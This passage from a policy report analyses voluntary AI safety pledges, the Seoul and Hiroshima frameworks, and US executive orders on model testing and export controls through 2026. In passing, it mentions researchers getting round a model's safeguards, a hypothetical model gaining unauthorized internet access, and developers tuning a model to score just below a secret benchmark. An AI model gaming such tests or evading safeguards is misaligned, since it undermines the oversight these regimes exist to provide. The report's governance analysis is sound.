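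Under the accord, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduced almost in full, each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
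2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

If a model under test gains unauthorized access to the open internet, the company's monitoring should detect it and raise an alarm. If it doesn't, the internal team should discover the gap, perhaps by staging a similar breach. The outside auditor should assess whether the team's checks work, and the directors should make sure the gap is fixed. Companies check their accounts in a similar way, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and an audit committee.

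The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it commits companies to fix the dangers they find, whereas the earlier pledge only had companies look for them. It doesn't commit a company to withhold a model until the fix is finished. It is also narrower than the 2023 commitments, since none of its four layers mentions the theft of model weights.

Under the 2026 accord, the companies control most of the checking. Each chooses its own auditor, which reports to a committee of the company's directors. No company has to publish the findings, although the accord's stated aims include public confidence in the technology. Customers and the public would have to trust the findings without seeing them, as they did in 2023.

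Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised the accord for not specifying who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them, or agree a scope so narrow that it excludes the largest risks. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the omission is clear from the accord's text.

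Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord has no penalty for violations and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump said that AI companies should police themselves. On the day he signed a document calling for outside auditors, he told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models.

### Follow-through, October to December 2026

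At the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the accord and said he would name someone to oversee it within days (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The first firm deadline came two months later, on 3 December, when an administration task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, met representatives of the six companies. They agreed that each company would form its internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*), though there is still no penalty for missing that date.

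Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, added that the companies had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The order is odd because the companies will hire auditors before agreeing on standards for the controls the auditors will assess. An auditor hired in December could help write good standards or sign a contract that the January standards make inadequate.

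By early December, the accord had produced a timetable, and the first deadline had not yet passed. Unlike the 2023 pledge, the 2026 pledge has an official body that follows up, the task force. The task force can ask a company why it has no auditor, but the accord gives it no power to do more.

Even if all six companies meet the deadline, this will be stronger evidence of the accord's effect at some companies than at others. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recorded that Anthropic's safety framework already contained commitments to third-party audits, so an audit there in January would be little evidence that the accord had an effect. It also found that the frameworks of the leading American developers sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. If a company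 that had never allowed such an audit hired an auditor in late December, that would be stronger evidence of an effect, provided that no law or customer had also demanded an audit.

### The case for pledges, and the critics' replies

The best argument for a pledge is that companies can make it quickly. The 2023 commitments came three months before President Biden's executive order and more than two years before California's frontier AI law. When the six companies signed in 2026, Congress was still at an impasse. Duball reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House AI task force. A short pledge is also easier to revise than a statute, and the 2026 signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. Wang and colleagues also saw some value in letting companies try different approaches and in having one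 set of promises apply across countries.

Pledges can also serve as a draft for later rules. The Biden White House said its executive order built on the 2023 commitments. The accord's signatories accepted that turning its steps into "laws or regulations" might make sense over time.

Critics fear that a pledge will take the place of law. Ee and O'Brien asked in 2023 whether the commitments would help bring about regulation or block it. Since then, the European Union and three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, so the pledge did not prevent legislation there. But Congress has passed none, and Duball described the 2026 accord as a stopgap while Trump continues to oppose a federal law.

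The people involved in the accord disagree about this too. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu read as a claim that the job was done. Wang and colleagues had warned that a public promise can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

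Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected self-regulation altogether. Duball quoted him as arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. Better auditing rules would not meet this objection, because an auditor can tell a board that a model is unsafe, but the accord does not reduce the commercial cost of delaying the model.

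## International voluntary codes: the Hiroshima Process and the Seoul commitments

Two other voluntary codes are international, unlike the White House pledges, which mostly American companies made to one government. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued the Hiroshima Process code of conduct in October 2023. Britain and South Korea obtained the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the signatories included American, Chinese, Korean, French, Canadian and Emirati firms. Companies report on the Hiroshima code through a public questionnaire. The Seoul signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by a fixed date, which is much easier for outsiders to check.

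### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

Japan launched the Hiroshima Process at the G7 summit it hosted in May 2023. Its code sets out 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, including finding and reducing risks throughout a system's life, reporting publicly, making AI-generated content identifiable and helping to develop technical standards. For more than a year, companies had no regular way to show whether they took these actions. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, then designed a questionnaire for this purpose and opened it in February 2025.

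*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) studied the first round of reporting. The questionnaire had 39 questions in seven areas, such as how an organisation evaluates risks, secures its systems and handles incidents. Answers had no set format or length. The OECD publishes them in full without reviewing or verifying them, and warns that taking part does not certify that a company follows the code.

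The OECD's register lists 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026, up to 19 November. Sixteen organisations reported in both years. The main AI developers responded as follows:

| Developer | 2025 | 2026, to 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft | Reported in April | Reported again, published in October |
| Amazon | Reported in October | No report |
| Cohere | No report | Reported, published in October |
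| Meta, xAI, Mistral, Nvidia | No report | No report |
| Chinese developers | No report | No report |

Most of the growth came from organisations that do not build frontier models. France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, had no reports in the first round and ten in 2026, including one from RATP, the Paris transport operator. A Korean preparatory school has reported twice. Meta has never reported, although *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists it and Mistral among the 17 organisations that helped to shape the questionnaire.

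Pledges to report have not reliably predicted who reports. When the OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire in May 2026, it named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete it (OECD, 2026). Only about 20 of them appeared in the register by 19 November. Mistral and Amazon were among those missing.

The answers are hard to use, partly because of how the questions were worded. Many asked whether an organisation did something without asking how. The 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues read ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide policy, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Most did not clearly separate what a company already did from what it planned to do. Companies described programmes for testing their own models by attacking them, but rarely gave error rates or other results. Some large developers mostly referred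 readers to documents they had already published.

OECD (2025) was more favourable, concluding from the same exercise that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. But the answers were unverified and came from volunteers, so they cannot establish this, and one round of reports is not enough to show that methods are becoming more sophisticated.

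Ema and colleagues' interviews with people from 11 reporting companies provide better evidence of an effect. Many said that preparing the report had made departments coordinate and had clarified who was responsible for what. Baker and colleagues suspected that this kind of internal learning was behind the improvement in American drinking water. But some companies had mainly rearranged information that was already public, and all the interviewees came from companies that had chosen to report.

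The second version of the questionnaire distinguishes companies that build models from those that build applications or use them, which should make answers easier to compare. A ranking is still unlikely soon, because when Ema and colleagues showed participants a sample, some objected strongly, and the researchers concluded that simple scores could drive volunteers away. Without a way to compare reports, however, a weak report does little harm to a company's reputation.

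### What the companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies accepted the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Four more joined later: Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax. The text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats the main promises from the 2023 White House pledge and adds eight new ones. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

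The central promise works in four steps:

1. The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it took further precautions.
2. It assesses its models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
3. If a model reaches a threshold, the company applies safeguards and judges how much risk remains.
4. If no safeguard can bring the risk below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

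Suppose a company sets its threshold at the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If a model in training passes that threshold and users can still get around every filter the company tries, the company must stop developing the model as well as withhold it from release. The 2023 pledge contained no requirement this strict.

Under the Seoul commitments, each company chooses its own threshold, runs its own assessment and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may change its approach if it publishes its reasons, and may withhold information that is too commercially sensitive, though it should share more detail with its home government. CSIS counted the commitments as one of the two lightest of the nine sets of rules it compared, and thought they probably reflected negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

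According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries also agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risk. Common thresholds would have removed much of each company's discretion.

### Who published a framework, and when

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has tracked the frameworks since they began. According to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), three of the 16 original signatories already had a framework. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the month of the summit.

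| Status | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Framework before Seoul | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 3 |
| Framework between Seoul and March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | 8 |
| Draft in February 2025, final version in August | xAI | 1 |
| A related document, but no framework for severe risks across the company's models | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| Nothing published by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 6 |

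The draft from xAI that METR examined in March 2025 was dated 20 February, ten days after the deadline. The six companies in the last row were missing from METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in March 2025 and nine months later. IBM had only summarised its existing governance, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices. If neither document counts, eight of the 20 signatories broke the promise, the figure given in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). None of the three Chinese signatories published a framework.

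The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that monitors technology companies, applied a stricter reading just after the deadline, checking the original 16 companies against every part of the commitment. It found that ten had missed at least one part, including Meta, which had published a framework. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, gives the watchdog's breakdown as six companies that fully complied, four that partly did and six that fell short.

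### How good the frameworks are

The Midas Project's highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and it gave six companies an F. METR records which elements each framework contains, without grading the frameworks. In its December 2025 edition, nine of the 12 frameworks set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six did both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. The Seoul promise covered both development and deployment, so by this count fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had included both in a framework.

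The most detailed rating is by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent (the highest standard). Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency. The overall score is a weighted average across four areas, two of which appear here.

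| Company | Overall | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 12% | 7% |

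Risk treatment covers the safeguards a company commits to, and risk governance covers who decides, who checks and what the public learns. G42's third place warrants some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The scores also predate the February 2026 version of Anthropic's framework.

Nuclear operators had decades to develop the practices in the benchmark, so a score of 34 per cent does not mean a company is a third of the way to safety. Stelling and colleagues therefore added a fairer comparison by combining the best score any company had earned on each criterion, which gave 54 per cent. A company could reach that score, three times the median of 18 per cent, just by copying what its competitors had already put in writing.

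Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk is too much, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Without such a definition, a company cannot keep the Seoul promise to hold risk below a threshold. Most companies relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, although the commitments state that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. A company could therefore release almost any model and still argue that it had kept its promise.

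These scores rate documents, which companies do not always follow. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card.

### How much of the adoption Seoul caused

The Seoul commitments did not cause the first safety frameworks. Anthropic's was eight months old by the time of the summit, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, describes the commitments as drawing on the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. Google DeepMind may have timed the publication of its framework for the summit, but it would probably have published something anyway.

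The case that the Seoul commitments led companies to write frameworks is much stronger for those that followed. Of the 13 original signatories without a framework, seven had at least a draft by March 2025. Cohere's document and xAI's draft both date from February, the month of the deadline. So many similar documents within a few months are unlikely to be a coincidence, and no other instrument required a published framework at that time. The EU's Code of Practice came out in July 2025, and California's governor signed SB 53 that September. METR also described the IBM and Samsung documents as responses to Seoul.

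Even so, some of them might have published without Seoul. The EU had passed its AI Act in mid-2024, and large developers knew that detailed rules would follow. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, published a framework in July 2024. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), only four companies had frameworks that September, and another 13 had signed the pledge at Seoul. Magic had therefore not yet signed, so the practice was already spreading without the pledge.

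Alibaba and DeepSeek, which neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework, are too different from Microsoft and Amazon to serve as a comparison. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) reports that seventeen Chinese developers made their own voluntary commitments around the end of 2024, including one to define "realistic safety risk baselines". The Seoul commitments may have prompted these too.

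The Seoul commitments most likely caused several large companies to write a framework, or to write one sooner. This effect is clearer than any from the 2023 White House pledge, probably because the Seoul commitments required a specific public document by a specific date. However, the effect is only on published text. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, but it had adopted its framework two and a half years earlier, before the Seoul commitments, so they deserve little credit for that decision.

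### From Paris to the proposed Manchester Compact

The first summit, held in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, was called the AI Safety Summit. The Paris meeting of February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and the New Delhi meeting of February 2026 the AI Impact Summit. CSIS found that the subject had changed with the name, from safety and governance to investment, adoption and each country's control over its own AI. China rejoined in Paris, signing the governments' declaration there after staying out of the one at Seoul, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*.

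The Hiroshima reporting scheme continued despite this change of subject. The OECD launched the questionnaire just before the Paris summit, and its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* records a later session on the scheme in New Delhi, co-hosted by the Japanese government and the Indian technology company Infosys. The scheme has a permanent secretariat and a yearly cycle, so it can continue when ministers lose interest. The Seoul commitments had no secretariat. After the Paris deadline, METR, SaferAI and the Midas Project did the public tracking, but none of them can require a company to answer.

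Britain has since tried to return international talks to safety. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out a plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to negotiate a Manchester Compact. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Incident disclosure and independent checks would fill two gaps in the Seoul commitments, which don't require companies to report incidents and let each company decide whether to involve outside evaluators. The compact is still a proposal and places no obligations on companies.

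### A model for legislators or a reason to wait

Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice and later became law. Two companies had them in 2023, 16 promised at Seoul to adopt them, and by the end of 2025 both California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice required them. CSIS found the same four duties in all nine sets of rules it compared: adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million.

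Seoul deserves only part of the credit, because legislators could have copied Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework without a summit. The summit added the endorsement of two governments and of companies that had never had a framework, which made it harder to argue that the duty was unworkable.

Law also influences the voluntary codes. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'*, noted that companies' Hiroshima reports emphasised EU legislation as a basis for how they govern AI. Some of the good practice described in those reports may therefore be compliance with European law.

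When legislators adopt an industry standard, they can adopt its weaknesses too. The laws now rely on the same documents whose vague thresholds Stelling and colleagues criticised. They warned that it remains legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework under SB 53. Fines for breaking a framework are little threat to a company whose framework makes few precise commitments.

Critics fear that international codes, like the White House pledges, delay law. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but thought regulation would have to accompany them, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported. Regulation did accompany them in the EU and three American states. Britain, which co-hosted Seoul, fits the critics' account better. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026, but Burnham indicated that international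 principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain might have delayed a bill for other reasons, such as fear of driving away investment. But the G20 could take years to agree on principles, and if Britain waits for it, British law will meanwhile give the Seoul promises no more force than they had in 2024.

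## Executive orders: from required reporting to voluntary model access

To change a private company's behavior by executive order, a president has to use powers that officials already have.

### How an order reaches a private company

The most direct route is an existing statute. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president collect information from companies to assess the industries that national defence depends on. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreigners in the United States.

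The government can also set conditions on what it buys. President Trump's 5 June 2026 memorandum on AI for national security requires agencies to ensure that any AI system they adopt is reliable and controllable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A developer can avoid such conditions by not selling to the government.

Finally, an order can redirect agencies. The White House order of June 2026 tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting, under existing criminal laws, people who use AI to break into computers. The December 2025 order against state AI laws also works through federal agencies. Neither instruction requires a developer to test or secure anything.

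### Order 14110 and the duty to report

President Biden used the Defense Production Act in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. A company above the threshold had to report:

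- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them from intruders;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how it protected those;
- the results of tests in which people attacked the model to find dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws and the ability to copy itself.

Companies also had to report the location and power of very large computing clusters.

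The order required developers to report the results of these tests, but not to run them, fix the problems they revealed or delay a release. A company that found its model could guide a novice through part of a biological attack had to tell the Commerce Department, but could release the model the same day. Any effect on safety practice would have had to be indirect, for example if staff took more care over results that officials would read.

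In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the act to compel developers to report, and the department later described a pilot survey. The government did not publish the companies' answers. Companies may have had few test results to report, since CSIS found few models above the threshold even in May 2026. But the duty also covered planned training runs, so a company could have had to report long before it finished a model.

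The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. It would have required companies to report each quarter whether they planned a covered training run or cluster in the next six months, and then to answer the department's questions within 30 days. Public comment closed on 11 October, but the department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

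Some Republicans had argued that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure supplies for national defence, not to supervise software developers. No court had settled that question when the order was revoked.

### What ended in January 2025, and what continued

The revocation is hard to use as a test of what the order had achieved because the reports were confidential. It ended the legal duty to report and the proposed rule, but outsiders cannot tell whether companies then stopped sending information or whether any of them changed a test or safeguard as a result.

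In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up around the time of the order. The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements gave the institute access to major new models for testing before and after release. The institute also planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, according to a news report republished on longform.social. The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for publishing the results.

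The agreements continued after the order ended, and the Trump administration kept the institute, now CAISI, and used it more. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that Meta had not signed one by late June, when the White House was pressing it to submit its models.

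| Practice | Before the revocation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | Compulsory, with a permanent rule under way | No federal duty |
| Test results sent to the Commerce Department | Compulsory above the threshold | Voluntary |
| Government tests of unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with two developers | Voluntary agreements with five developers |

These agreements could survive the revocation of Order 14110 because they never depended on its reporting duty. The order may still have been necessary, since the agreements needed an office with staff who could test a model, and that office might not have existed without it. A president can revoke an order in a day and still keep the institutions that came out of it, if the new administration finds them useful. CAISI's work on cyberattacks and national security suited the Trump administration's priorities.

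The three agreements of May 2026 also cannot be credited to the order, which had been revoked 16 months earlier. Anthropic had restricted Mythos in April, and the White House was already considering new orders on AI. The three companies may have wanted to learn from CAISI's tests, or to show that they did not need to be compelled.

The prospect of revocation can weaken an order even while it is in force. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Order 14110, so by the time the Commerce Department proposed its rule, companies could see that the reporting duty might not last six months and had little reason to spend heavily on a permanent reporting system. A final rule would have been harder to withdraw, because an agency must normally publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that can survive a lawsuit. The Biden administration did not finish the rule in the almost 15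 months it had.

### Order 14409, step by step

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, the order of 2 June 2026, has some of the same aims but no reporting duty. Its procedure for frontier models has five steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out advanced cyber operations. They also set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
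2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is developing would be covered.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure.

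Suppose a new model can find unknown flaws in the software that controls water pumps. Government testers could measure how well it does this, and a water company chosen as a trusted partner could use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software before an attacker had the same tool. This early access would reduce risk even if the model never changed.

The order has no provision for what happens if the government finds a serious danger and the developer wants to go ahead anyway. It also gives testers little time. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

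| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | To report | None |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Above a classified level of cyber capability |
| What the government receives | Written information, including test results | Access to the model itself |
| Dangers covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying and others | Cyberattacks |
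| Outcome | Revoked before the permanent rule was ready | Framework finished in August 2026 but not published |

Direct access to a model allows better verification than a developer's report, because testers can look for dangers the developer missed or played down. A capability threshold also tracks danger more closely than a computing threshold, since a small model can be good at hacking. But a company can estimate its computing use before training starts, whereas it cannot check its model against a secret benchmark without asking the government.

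The new order is also much narrower. The Congressional Research Service described a shift from AI safety to AI security, and warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. A developer could follow every step in the order without showing the government how its model handles requests about dangerous viruses.

### Two releases that changed in June 2026

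The clearest changes in developers' decisions came before the framework existed. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. The export directive of 12 June barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

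The Commerce Department issued the directive as an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs an export licence. Lawfare explained that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule requires. It also explained that American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. According to Just Security, the department had often sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chip-making equipment to China. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported that the letter to Anthropic relied partly on the emerging-technologies section of the 2018 export control act (section 4817).

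It is less clear that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the letter covered the models themselves rather than particular outputs, and the department had previously said that potential access to technology did not by itself count as a release of it. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. In one case Fable had written code to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested,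 some much weaker, could do the same.

Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the letter. According to S&P Global, he said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If that account is right, CAISI's testing gave little support to the view that the original safeguards were reckless.

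Still, the directive changed Anthropic's practice. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised the government more early access to models and safeguards, faster warnings about new ways round those safeguards, and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work, but the classifier responded directly to the report behind the directive. The classifier's benefit is harder to judge. Programmers now had more harmless requests refused, and attackers lost little if weaker models could already do what it blocks.

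OpenAI's case involved a request rather than a legal order. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a preview to about 20 companies the next day. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The administration then cleared a wide release. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) gave the release date as Thursday 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

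OpenAI would probably not have limited GPT‑5.6 Sol's release so tightly on its own. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company was acting at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI also judged that the model had not reached the highest cyber danger level in the company's safety framework. However, it cited uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release, so it might have chosen some gradual rollout anyway.

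Public evidence does not show how much credit Order 14409 deserves. OpenAI had said in early June that it would comply with the order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*), and it described the limited preview as a temporary step while officials worked out the framework. But the government had also just forced a competitor's newest models off the market, which must have made a voluntary request harder to refuse.

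The directive was consistent with the order's provision on licensing. That provision means only that the order's section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licences, and another clause preserves every power that agencies have under other laws. The order therefore did not protect developers from compulsory controls under those laws.

Both companies objected to the improvised process, but neither rejected a government role. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, provided it was exercised through a transparent process set out in statute. It warned that a standard of recalling models over one narrow weakness would halt almost all new releases if applied to every developer.

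### A framework that outsiders cannot read

On 4 August, the administration briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft on the finished framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. There is no public list of participants or of models they have submitted. Under the order, officials were to design the framework with developers, but Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before the briefing.

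The public knows the framework's contents only from press reports. According to Nolan, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk, but someone familiar with the briefing said it did not clearly define either condition. Developers should submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies will review them. During the review, the models stay in a high-security environment that logs access in detail.

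The company's own employees would also have limited access to the model during the review. This restriction could affect safety practice more than the test itself, since developers often use new models internally for weeks or months before release. It would also be a greater burden on developers, because their engineers would lose a valuable tool for up to 30 days.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. Some people in the industry think this helps open-weight developers by giving them one fewer hurdle. Others told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials, although their developers would have had little reason to volunteer.

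In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official defended the decision not to publish, saying that being unclassified does not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Secrecy makes sense for the benchmark, since a developer that knew the exact test could train a model to score just below the threshold. It is harder to justify for the rules on who may take part, how long a review lasts and who counts as a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that even the possible role of allied governments was unclear.

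People with opposite views of regulation criticized the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the scheme "de facto licensing" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's approach. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill for civilian-led oversight, objected to leaving oversight with the national security agencies.

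Secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring the framework's effect, because they do not know which models the government has reviewed or what changed afterwards. Semafor reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. If so, much of it may formalise what CAISI and the developers were already doing by July.

### Who checks the NSA's decision

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. If the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, the official best placed to notice the gap would be the same person who had approved the benchmark.

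The order spreads authority slightly more widely than Liu suggests. Three departments are responsible for developing the benchmark, and the NSA director must consult several other officials before making a determination. But all of them belong to the same administration, and the director makes the final decision, so Liu's main point holds. When the administration publicly defended the framework, it addressed secrecy but not this objection.

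Liu proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. They have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they do not depend on AI developers for funding. Government officials would still make the final decision. Liu also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none. A hospital group that wants early access to protect its systems has no public standard to meet.

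An extra assessor would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review. Liu acknowledged this but thought it manageable. The centres could reduce the time needed by checking the benchmark in advance, so that only disputed decisions needed a second opinion.

### When the government opposes a developer's restrictions

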